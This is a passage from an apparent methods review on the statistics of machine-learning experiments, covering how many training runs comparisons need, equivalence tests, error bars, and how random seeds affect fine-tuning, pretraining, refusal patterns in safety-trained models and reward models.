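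Its retractions are stronger evidence that single runs can mislead. An earlier draft reported no successes in 14 tests of the filter-button repair and concluded that training could not teach this action. Five new runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. In another case, the success rate seemed to rise smoothly from 0.47 to 0.82 with more training examples, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with three draws of the training data.

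### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer compares two training recipes with n independent runs of each. If the results of individual runs have standard deviation σ under both recipes, the difference between the two averages has variance σ²/n + σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference δ were exactly that large, half of all experiments would fall short of the threshold by chance. For 80% of them to pass it, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

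n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

where z_α/2 = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84. With σ = 5 points, the number of runs in each arm is:

| True difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 98 |

Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. The formula treats σ as known, so a real experiment needs slightly more, for example 17 runs instead of 16.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If the results of the two runs in a pair have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is the formula's number of runs per arm multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference takes 20 pairs instead of 98 runs per arm.

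The self-published book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses the unpaired formula with σ = 5 points, a value from Verma's own experiments. Most of the book's thresholds are consistent with each other, and its figure of 99 runs for a 2-point gain differs from 98 only through rounding. But one table rates a 5-point gain over three runs as "suggestive", while its caption calls the same result defensible. The caption is wrong, because the book's formula requires 16 runs for a gain of that size. Three runs per arm would detect a true 5-point difference less than a quarter of the time and reach 80% power only for differences of about 11 points or more.

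Verma also points out that σ must reflect variation between training runs, not between checkpoints of one run or between test questions. Reducing σ can be more efficient than adding runs, because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ². In the book's example, reducing σ threefold cuts the number of runs from 56 to six or seven.

A value of σ measured in one project can be badly wrong for another. On the filter button, where σ was about 30 points, Sahu and Pandey estimate that separating two settings 18 points apart would take about 46 runs of each. They also calculate that if other researchers' results varied as much, a single-run comparison would show a true gain of 7.7 points as a loss 33% to 44% of the time.

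A small pilot experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs (σ). In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculated that one comparison, piloted with two runs per method, could need anywhere from 4 to 3,542 runs. They recommend planning with an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance, because a pilot whose results happen to vary little would otherwise lead to an experiment with too few runs.

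More runs are not always the best purchase. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of small agent to find an object in a grid world, with 30 seeds each, and tested every agent repeatedly on 64 maps. For n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests per map, the variance of an average score on these maps is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s n_m n_r)

The middle term covers maps that are easier for some seeds than for others. Only a larger n_s reduces the seed term. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success rate between the two kinds of agent took 11 paired seeds, and testing each agent three times lowered this only to 9. A yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task was much noisier and needed 93 seeds, which repeated tests reduced to 46.

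A claim about new maps adds σ²_map / n_m to the variance of the estimate, where σ²_map is the variance between maps and n_m is the number of maps tested. Running more seeds does not reduce this term. Likewise, a claim about how a language model performs on prompts in general needs a large and varied set of test prompts.

### Showing that a change makes no difference

Small experiments usually find no significant difference between two learning rates, whether or not one exists, so a developer can't conclude from such a finding that the result is robust. In the example with σ = 5 points and three runs per arm, the test would miss a true 5-point difference more than three-quarters of the time.

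An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other, and the data must rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which work as follows:

1. Test whether the data rule out a difference of −m or lower, at the 5% level.
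2. Test whether they rule out a difference of +m or higher, also at the 5% level.
3. Declare equivalence within the margin only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 shows equivalence but an interval from −4 to 5 does not, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

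If the true difference is zero, the number of runs needed in each arm for 80% power is

n = 2 (1.645 + 1.282)² σ² / m²

The value 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the test can fail at either end, with a 10% chance at each. With σ = 5 points, a 5-point margin needs 18 runs per arm and a 2-point margin needs 108. These counts assume the true difference is zero, which is the most favourable case. If the true difference is 2 points, showing that it is smaller than 5 points takes 35 runs per arm.

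Knopov and Shvai apply this approach to two methods of training an image model. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. It would have needed 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. In simulations, their planning formula was reliable with five or more runs per method, so they advise using at least five even when the formula gives a smaller number.

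Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that send each token through different parts of the network. Five of its ten pairs were equivalent within a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were within 0.03. A researcher who sees such results before choosing the margin could pick one that supports a preferred conclusion.

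Some studies avoid this problem by reporting the smallest equivalence margin their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for models' ability to report on their own computation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports this margin but treats it as a bound on the size of the effect, because showing equivalence requires a margin fixed in advance.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the stated margin of 10. However, a 10-point margin would be too wide for many claims about robustness.

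An equivalence test on average scores does not show whether two models answer the same questions correctly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models before and after compression, which stores the weights with less precision. Overall accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, two compression methods differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, although one model was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of them. Each method uses a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and changing that sample reversed the ranking of the methods in 5 of 8 settings.

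The number of test questions needed to show that two fixed models are equally accurate depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Singh calculates that the mathematics comparison needs 2,730 questions for a 2-point margin and 80% power. But the calculation uses a normal quantile of 0.84 where an equivalence test needs 1.282, so 2,730 questions give only 60% power, and reaching 80% takes about 3,780. A claim about the compression methods themselves would also require repeating them with new samples.

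### Error bars for test items

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p on n independent items is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It works well for large tests but breaks down when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. If a model fails all 15 of its attempts, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

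Sahu and Pandey's original agent succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts at a task on the LinkedIn copy, so the Wilson interval for its success rate is 0% to 20%. The repaired agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, giving an interval of 22% to 61%. The repair clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If each group has m items and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 questions in groups of five and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the test is as informative as 333 independent questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Knopov and Shvai note that Miller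 (2024) brought standard errors for grouped questions into language-model evaluation.

The same correction applies to repeated runs that share a source of variation. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in notes that an AI agent writes to itself, describes 45 runs in which five models shared each seed. Results with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, giving a design effect of about 3.75, so the 45 runs provided only as much information as 12 independent runs. Running more models on the same seeds would have added very little.

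Pooling test items from several training runs can make an error bar far too narrow. For the filter button, Sahu and Pandey pooled 21 screens from each of five runs and reported an average of 0.53 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.63, which is the interval for 105 independent tests. Treating each run as one observation gives an interval from about 0.05 to the top of the scale, although five such uneven results fit the usual assumptions poorly. The lower end of this wider interval is about the same as the agent's success rate before training, 0.05, so the evidence that the training method works reliably is much weaker than the pooled interval suggests.

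In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, 95% intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference between two methods only about 53% of the time when variation between runs was large. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals still did not account for that variation. Resampling both runs and items worked much better, but with two runs per method the intervals still contained the true difference only about 84% of the time.

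### Comparing item profiles

Noisy measurements make the correlation between two models' item profiles lower than the models' true similarity. If a researcher estimates each prompt's refusal rate from only a few responses, some of the measured differences between the models come from random sampling.

Spearman's correction removes this effect on average. Write each measured profile as a true profile plus independent noise. The noise leaves the covariance between the two models unchanged but increases both variances. The reliability of a profile, ρ, is the share of its measured variance that is real, so the observed correlation r equals the true correlation times √(ρ_a ρ_b). Dividing gives

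corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

A researcher can estimate ρ_a by testing model a twice, with fresh responses each time, and correlating the two profiles. If this repeat correlation is 0.75 for each of two models, and their profiles correlate with each other at 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, so the uncorrected figure understates how alike the models are.

The formula also limits how much of the difference between two correlations can be due to measurement noise. Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.985 for new post-training seeds and 0.814 for new pretraining seeds. An observed correlation cannot exceed √(ρ_a ρ_b) except by chance, so if these figures are uncorrected and come from equally reliable tests, the reliability must be at least about 0.985. Correcting 0.814 for noise would then raise it to at most about 0.83, which means noise cannot explain the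 effect of the pretraining seed.

If the reliabilities are uncertain, the corrected value is uncertain too, and it can exceed 1. The correction also fails if the noise in the two profiles is correlated, for example because one unreliable grader scored both models. Any correlation also depends on the choice of prompts. A test that mixes very easy and very hard prompts can give a high correlation even if the models differ on most prompts of medium difficulty.

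### Choices in the analysis

Researchers also make choices after training, such as how to extract an answer from a model's output or which metric to report. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers from the same outputs of one model raised its measured accuracy on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%. Verma describes a trained model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when it answered directly, but 23.6 points lower when both models reasoned at length first.

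Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, tests whether a conclusion depends on choices made in the analysis. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, compute the result for every sensible combination and report all the results. With three extraction rules, two ways of generating answers and four metrics, there are 24 versions of the analysis. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and shows which choices produced each one. If recipe B beats recipe A in 23 of the 24 versions, its advantage hardly depends on these choices. If B wins only under one extraction rule, the researcher should check whether that rule misreads A's answers.

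The 24 versions reuse the same trained models, so they are not independent experiments. All of them can show a difference that a new seed would reverse, so researchers still need repeated training runs. The result also depends on which options researchers include. Many nearly identical metrics can make a conclusion look more robust than it is, and an indefensible option can make it look fragile. Extending the method to training choices takes much more compute, because each new combination of hyperparameters requires at least one new run.

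### Tuning each arm separately

Comparing two recipes fairly usually requires tuning each one separately. If a developer finds the best learning rate for recipe A and then uses it for recipe B, the measured difference partly reflects how much that setting hurts B's performance. Comparing LoRA ranks at a single learning rate has the same problem.

Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for each of two agents without long-term memory. One agent did best at 0.001, averaging 62% success over training. The other did best at 0.0003, averaging 42%, and scored 31% and 12% at the other two rates. Using 0.001 for both would have widened the gap between them from 20 points to at least 31. The search used three seeds that did not appear in the final comparison, which prevented lucky tuning runs from inflating the results. But several other arms of the study kept the default learning rate, so not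 every comparison was equally well tuned.

Tuning each training recipe separately is fair only if every recipe gets a similar amount of search and the same selection rule, because a larger search finds better settings even when the recipes are equally good. Separate tuning can also change which runs look best. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that, for an image generator trained with 25 seeds, adjusting one generation setting separately for each trained model halved the spread in image quality between seeds. It also changed how the seeds ranked, with a correlation of only 0.73 between the rankings before and after the adjustment.

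## Experiments that change only the random seed

Retraining a model with a new seed is the simplest test of robustness, since it needs no new data or settings. Most of these experiments repeat only fine-tuning, because repeating pretraining takes far more compute.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. The table shows six tasks whose questions each have two possible answers. Disagreement is the share of questions that two models answer differently, averaged over pairs of the five models. The last column gives the disagreement expected if the models made errors independently.

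| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Disagreement | Disagreement with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4% | 15% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 points | 3% | 10% |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 21% | 43% |
| MultiRC: is this answer about a passage correct? | 79.0% | 12.2 points | 24% | 33% |
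| COPA: which cause or effect is more likely? | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 32% | 39% |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 69.6% | 18.2 points | 28% | 42% |

On QQP and QNLI, changing the seed hardly affects accuracy but changes 3% to 4% of the answers. The models disagree much less than they would if their errors were independent, as one would expect if fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint end in the same region of the loss landscape. But on COPA, disagreement is only a little below the level expected from independent errors, so starting from the same checkpoint doesn't always make models' errors similar.

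The spread on the last three tasks looks more like occasional failed runs than small variations around an average. The RTE figures are consistent with three runs at about 84% and two that did no better than guessing. RTE is also part of GLUE, where the same base model averaged 84.0%. If two of the five SuperGLUE runs did fail, no run scored near the average of 69.6%, and a developer who trained only once would have seen a score of either about 84% or roughly chance.

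No seed did best across the tasks, including 42, which some researchers believe gives better results. Tasks with larger training sets tended to have somewhat more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.41), but 13 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

Much larger models can also have an occasional bad run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos started their three Greek runs from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion for each token. They trained a LoRA add-on, and the seed set its initial values and the order of the examples. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, averaged across mathematics, commonsense and logic. The second run's logic score of 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, accounts for most of the gap. That run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%.

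In one case, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements did not change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in which answer the model favours, not a loss of ability. If so, part of the variation in accuracy comes from which answer models favour, and a differently designed test might show less variation.

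The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using 4.4 points, the team calculated that it would need about 11 runs per recipe to have 90% power to detect a 6.3-point effect, the largest it had seen in single runs. Detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs per recipe. The team repeated seeds for only one model family, so its results for OpenAI's and NVIDIA's models depend on the assumption that those models' scores vary by a similar amount.

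The same uncertainty weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Choosing 15,607 training examples for the structure of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and choosing the same number at random gave 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that data selection has no effect. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the 95% interval for that difference is about plus or minus 12 points, so the comparison can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

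A real effect can be smaller than the gap between two seeds. In one of the team's comparisons, which concerned a second phase of training that included answers without written reasoning, the difference was 6.9 points, less than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds. But the estimate came from 15 separately trained models, and randomly relabelling them would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0008).

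### Contrasts that survive a new seed

The difference between two measurements can be much more stable than the measurements themselves, as a study of pretraining shows. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly, before ordinary pretraining, on artificial sequences of brackets in which each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Earlier researchers had found that this warm-up helps and suggested that it teaches the model something about grammar.

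Most of the team's results come from single runs. For one configuration, a 3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on web text, the team ran both arms with each of three seeds. Each seed set new initial weights and a new data order, and for a given seed the two arms started from the same weights.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ten benchmarks, no warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
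| Change in that average with the warm-up | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Change on a grammar test, in points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Change in prediction error on repeated word lists (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The three differences in benchmark average give a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.1 points, so three pairs of runs are enough to establish a gain this small. The team had chosen this configuration partly because it showed the largest gain at that size, which could have exaggerated the first result, but the two new seeds gave almost the same gain. The interval for the grammar test runs from −1.3 to 1.8 points, so there could be no effect or a fairly large one in either direction.

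Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the warm-up improves a model's ability to retrieve earlier text, not its grammar. But the test with repeated word lists, which measures retrieval, also has an interval that includes zero in this configuration. Their better evidence is that retrieval improved in all 12 combinations of model size and training data, although the other 11 had only one run per arm.

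The gain from the warm-up was stable across seeds, but there was no gain at the same size with the training mixture of another model, OLMo 3. Results also varied somewhat between benchmarks. The gain on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, was 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points, while the change on RACE, a reading test, was −0.6, −0.4 and +0.6.

A single run can give an early warning that a measure is unstable. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the warm-up's effect at the last checkpoint with its average over the second half of training. The two had opposite signs in 6 of the 12 combinations for the grammar test and in none for the benchmark average. The grammar test and retrieval were the measures on which the effect changed sign between seeds.

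Reinforcement learning can also produce stable contrasts. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems. One version of the reward required a program to pass every test. A looser version counted only tests whose input was shorter than 1,000 characters, so a slow program could still earn the reward. The team trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with three seeds for each version and for a third one in between. These are the results for the larger model, as averages and standard deviations across seeds:

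| | Looser reward | Reward for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: program too slow or used too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The two rewards' overall solve rates differed by only 0.1 points, too little to rank them, but the rewards produced different kinds of failure. The differences in failures, 8.6 and 11.5 points, are several times the spread between seeds, so three runs each are enough to establish their direction. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off between kinds of failure, but its solve rates varied more, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1 point.

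The contrast also held after Zheng and colleagues rechecked programs that ran out of time, which may contain bugs that the test never reaches. They reran these programs with 100 times the time limit and had another model judge those that still failed. Depending on the setting, they reclassified 5% to 32% of these failures as incorrect programs. They repeated training with new seeds only for models that write a program after a single stretch of reasoning, and not for the models they trained that could use tools or a computer terminal.

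### Repeated pretraining

Pretraining with many seeds is practical mainly for small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed a broadly consistent course across seeds, except in a few outlier runs.

Models that develop similarly can still make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. They describe four phases: an initial phase in which all predictions are close to uniform, a sharp convergence, a sharp divergence and a slow reconvergence. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged. Models agreed more on frequent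 words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

This pattern fits underspecification, since the training data contain the least information about rare words. It also suggests that the pretraining seed may matter less in larger models. But neither study included models trained to refuse harmful requests, so the studies don't show whether a new pretraining run changes safety behaviour.

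### Refusal in 150 models

Chang and colleagues repeated both stages of training to answer that question. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models by Magnusson and colleagues (2025) with three pretraining runs on each of 25 corpora. The corpora differ in their text sources, filtering and mixing. Each run covered 100 billion tokens, and its seed set both the initial weights and the data order.

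Each of the 75 base models then received the same safety training twice, which produced 150 models. The training was supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included examples of refusal, followed by DPO. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, and an automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. One response per prompt would have been weak evidence, because a model's safety decision can change from one sample to another. Larsen (2026), which they cite, found that this happens on about a quarter of prompts.

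The first column of numbers below gives the average correlation between two models' item profiles, after Spearman's correction for sampling noise. The next column covers the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often, and gives the other model's failure rate on them divided by the first model's. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the other model also failed that often, among those on which one model failed at least 90% of the time.

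| What two models share | Profile correlation | Relative failure rate on the first model's worst tenth | Failures of 90% or more that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Corpus only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Sharing a corpus raised the correlation by 0.032 (interval 0.024 to 0.043), and sharing a pretraining run raised it by 0.173 (0.167 to 0.179), over five times as much. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 corpora, and the increase from sharing a run ranged from 0.145 to 0.209. The team had fixed its predictions before running the experiments.

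These profiles are distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. Each of the 75 pretraining runs had two safety-trained models. The team used one as a reference and matched the other to the most similar of the 75 references. The match was correct every time with the full set of prompts and 98% of the time with 50 randomly chosen prompts. When models came from an unfamiliar pretraining run, the team matched them to the correct corpus in only 24 of 50 cases, compared with 2 expected by chance.

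Models from different pretraining runs on the same corpus still have similar profiles, because some prompts are hard for all of these models and others are easy. On the prompts where one model failed most, a model from another run failed only about 7% less often. For 1,212 prompts assembled from recurring parts, the team estimated how much each part affected refusals and subtracted that effect. The benefit of sharing a pretraining run then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The differences between runs therefore lie mostly in how models respond to particular prompts, after accounting for the difficulty common to all the models.

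### Average rates and item profiles

Two models can fail to refuse at different average rates but show the same pattern of failures across prompts. If one model fails on four prompts at rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and another at rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their averages differ by 10 percentage points, but the correlation between their rates is exactly 1, because adding a constant to every rate doesn't change the correlation.

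Chang and colleagues split the variance of the average failure rate between the corpus, the pretraining run and the post-training seed, and their correlations allow a rough version of the same split for profiles. Suppose that each standardised profile is the sum of four independent parts, one common to all 150 models and one each from the corpus, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. The correlation between two models then equals the share of variance in the parts they have in common:

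- common to all models: 0.779
- corpus: 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032
- pretraining run: 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173
- post-training seed: 1 − 0.984 = 0.016

The last three add up to 0.221, the variance due to differences between models. Dividing each by 0.221 gives shares that can be compared with those for the average rate.

| Source | Share of variance in the average rate | Share of differences between item profiles |
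|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% (interval 12% to 70%) | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% (16% to 59%) | 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% (11% to 37%) | 7% |

Average rates and item profiles therefore depend on different parts of the training configuration. The evidence is strongest for the pretraining run, whose share of the profile differences is well above the upper end of the interval for its share of the average rate. The corpus appears to matter more for average rates than for profiles, but this is not established, because its share of the average rate could be as low as 12%, about the same as its share of the profile differences.

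The post-training seed has almost no effect on which prompts a model fails on, but it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how often models fail, so both quantities need testing. Chang and colleagues also cite Fraser and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's overall harmfulness shifts with the fine-tuning seed even when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

The variance shares also help in deciding which runs to repeat. An estimate of a corpus's average failure rate from a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models, each safety-trained once, reduces the error to 1.99 points. If the shares in the table apply to these figures, repeating only the safety training on one base model would reduce the error from 3.44 to about 3.1 points, while adding a second pretraining run would reduce it to about 2.4.

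### Pretraining again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues repeated the original pretraining run twice with the same seed, but on different hardware and software. These reruns show how much of the effect of a new pretraining seed comes just from training again. They gave each rerun the same safety training with four post-training seeds.

The original run and its two reruns with the same seed had pairwise correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851. Ordinary runs on this corpus with different seeds had pairwise correlations from 0.793 to 0.833. Using the same seed raised the average correlation by 0.030 (interval 0.021 to 0.040), less than a fifth of the increase from sharing the finished base model.

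Rounding, rather than the change of hardware and software, is the likely main reason the runs differed. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, but they matched each other only 0.011 more closely than the first rerun matched the original, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

Changes late in pretraining can also affect refusals. Chang and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2026) gave identical post-training to branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their training text, and found that the branches refused differently.

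A developer who records the seed, code and data can repeat the procedure but can't expect the same refusals. To preserve the pattern of refusals, the developer must keep the base model's weights. The evidence comes from reruns of a single base model, and the intervals reflect uncertainty about prompts, not about how other base models would behave.

### Checks on the refusal result

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety data, so the result might have depended on that data. Chang and colleagues retrained three base models, replacing the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. The benefit of sharing a pretraining run was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds with the original data. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on the original safety data, though the check used only one replacement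 corpus and left the DPO stage unchanged.

The automatic judge was a more serious concern, because it often failed to recognise refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, but after auditing them the team estimated the true rate at 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%). Two models with the same base may also produce nearly identical responses. The judge would then make the same mistakes on both, which would inflate the correlation between the models.

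To test for that, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced each response or how the judge had labelled it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the human labels, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.156, compared with 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same responses. The judge's labels may therefore overstate the effect somewhat. The interval for the human figure, 0.036 to 0.294, is wide but excludes zero.

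The pattern also appeared in smaller models. On one corpus, the benefit of sharing a pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These values show no steady trend, so they are a poor basis for predicting results in larger models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models reconverge slowly, which is a reason to expect smaller differences, but nobody has measured this for refusals above 1 billion parameters.

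Much of that gap exists because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and one run of a 7-billion-parameter model took Madaan and colleagues (2025) about 15,000 processor-hours. Commercial models also go through much longer post-training, usually with reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. More post-training could increase the influence of its seed beyond the 7% share found here.

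### Levels, contrasts and item profiles

The amount that scores varied across seeds differed widely between these experiments. For RoBERTa-large alone, the standard deviation ranged from 0.07 to 18 points, depending on the task. In models of about the same size, it was 4.4 points for the Greek accuracy scores and 0.5 points or less for the solve rates in the programming study.

A difference between training recipes can also change with the seed, and it is more likely to hold when it is large compared with its own variation between pairs of runs. In the Greek study, the standard deviation of the difference is about 6.2 points if the runs are independent (√2 × 4.4), and the largest difference seen in single runs was 6.3. In the programming study, the difference in slow or memory-intensive programs was 8.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The pre-pretraining gain was only 1.8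 points, but its standard deviation across pairs was about 0.1, so a small difference can be more reliable than a large one. These standard deviations are rough because they come from three runs per arm, but the ratios of difference to standard deviation, about 1, 5 and 16, are far enough apart to explain why single runs could not separate the recipes in the first study while the other two found clear effects.

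The effect of a new seed on item profiles depends on which stage of training gets it, but pretraining is not always the more influential stage. Chang and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues (2021), who studied BERT models with repeated pretraining and fine-tuning. In that study, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement between predictions than a new fine-tuning seed, the opposite of the result for refusals.

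One possible explanation is that the two fine-tuning seeds controlled different things. Fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a new final layer with random weights, while the post-training seed in the refusal study changed only the order of the examples. The type of behaviour and the amount of fine-tuning data also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference was the cause. Repeating both stages with current language models, and measuring refusals and ordinary task answers in the same models, could separate these explanations.

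## Experiments on reward models

Retraining a reward model can change its scores, and therefore any language model later trained on them. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy varies little with the random seed, but the scores of individual responses and the choice of the best response vary much more.

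### Crossing pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early and unusually complete test of how random seeds affect reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, using different fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. Changing the pretraining seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of text.

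The reward models had three tasks: judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging how helpful an assistant's replies are, and judging whether a news summary is consistent with its article. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. At 3 billion parameters, for example, accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, plus or minus 0.8.

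To see how the reward models behaved on other responses, the team used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other reward models then scored that response. The table shows how much of the improvement measured by the selecting model also appeared in the other models' scores, calculated from the paper's averages. The selecting model chose from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

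| Size | Summaries: same pretraining run | Summaries: different run | Replies: same pretraining run | Replies: different run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

When one reward model selects a response, about a fifth to a quarter of the apparent improvement disappears if a reward model from another pretraining run scores the same response. Only 6% to 11% disappears if the second reward model shares the first one's pretraining run, so its score makes the response look better than a score from a separately pretrained model would.

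The choices were less stable. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. Chance would give 6%. This is a demanding test of agreement because a tiny change in score can decide between two good candidates. With only two candidates, the models agreed 86% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 78% if they did not.

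As in the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run were more alike, but the fine-tuning seed mattered much more than in that study. At 3 billion parameters, reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed about the best of 16 summaries 43% of the time, and those from different pretraining runs disagreed 60% of the time. The effect of the fine-tuning seed also grew with size, as changing it alone produced only 30% disagreement among the smallest models. This trend is suggestive at best, because there were only five pretraining runs per size and the agreement rates have no uncertainty intervals.

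### How a policy inherits the errors of one reward model

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is its true value t plus an error e. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(βt) × exp(βe), up to a constant for the prompt. An error that raises the score therefore increases a response's probability as much as an equal increase in true value would.

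Two responses might be equally good and equally likely at the start, with β = 2. If one reward model overrates the first response by 1 point, the policy ends up giving that response 88% of the probability, since exp(2) is about 7.4. If retraining the reward model with a new seed moves the error to the second response, the first gets 12%. The two reward models might have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

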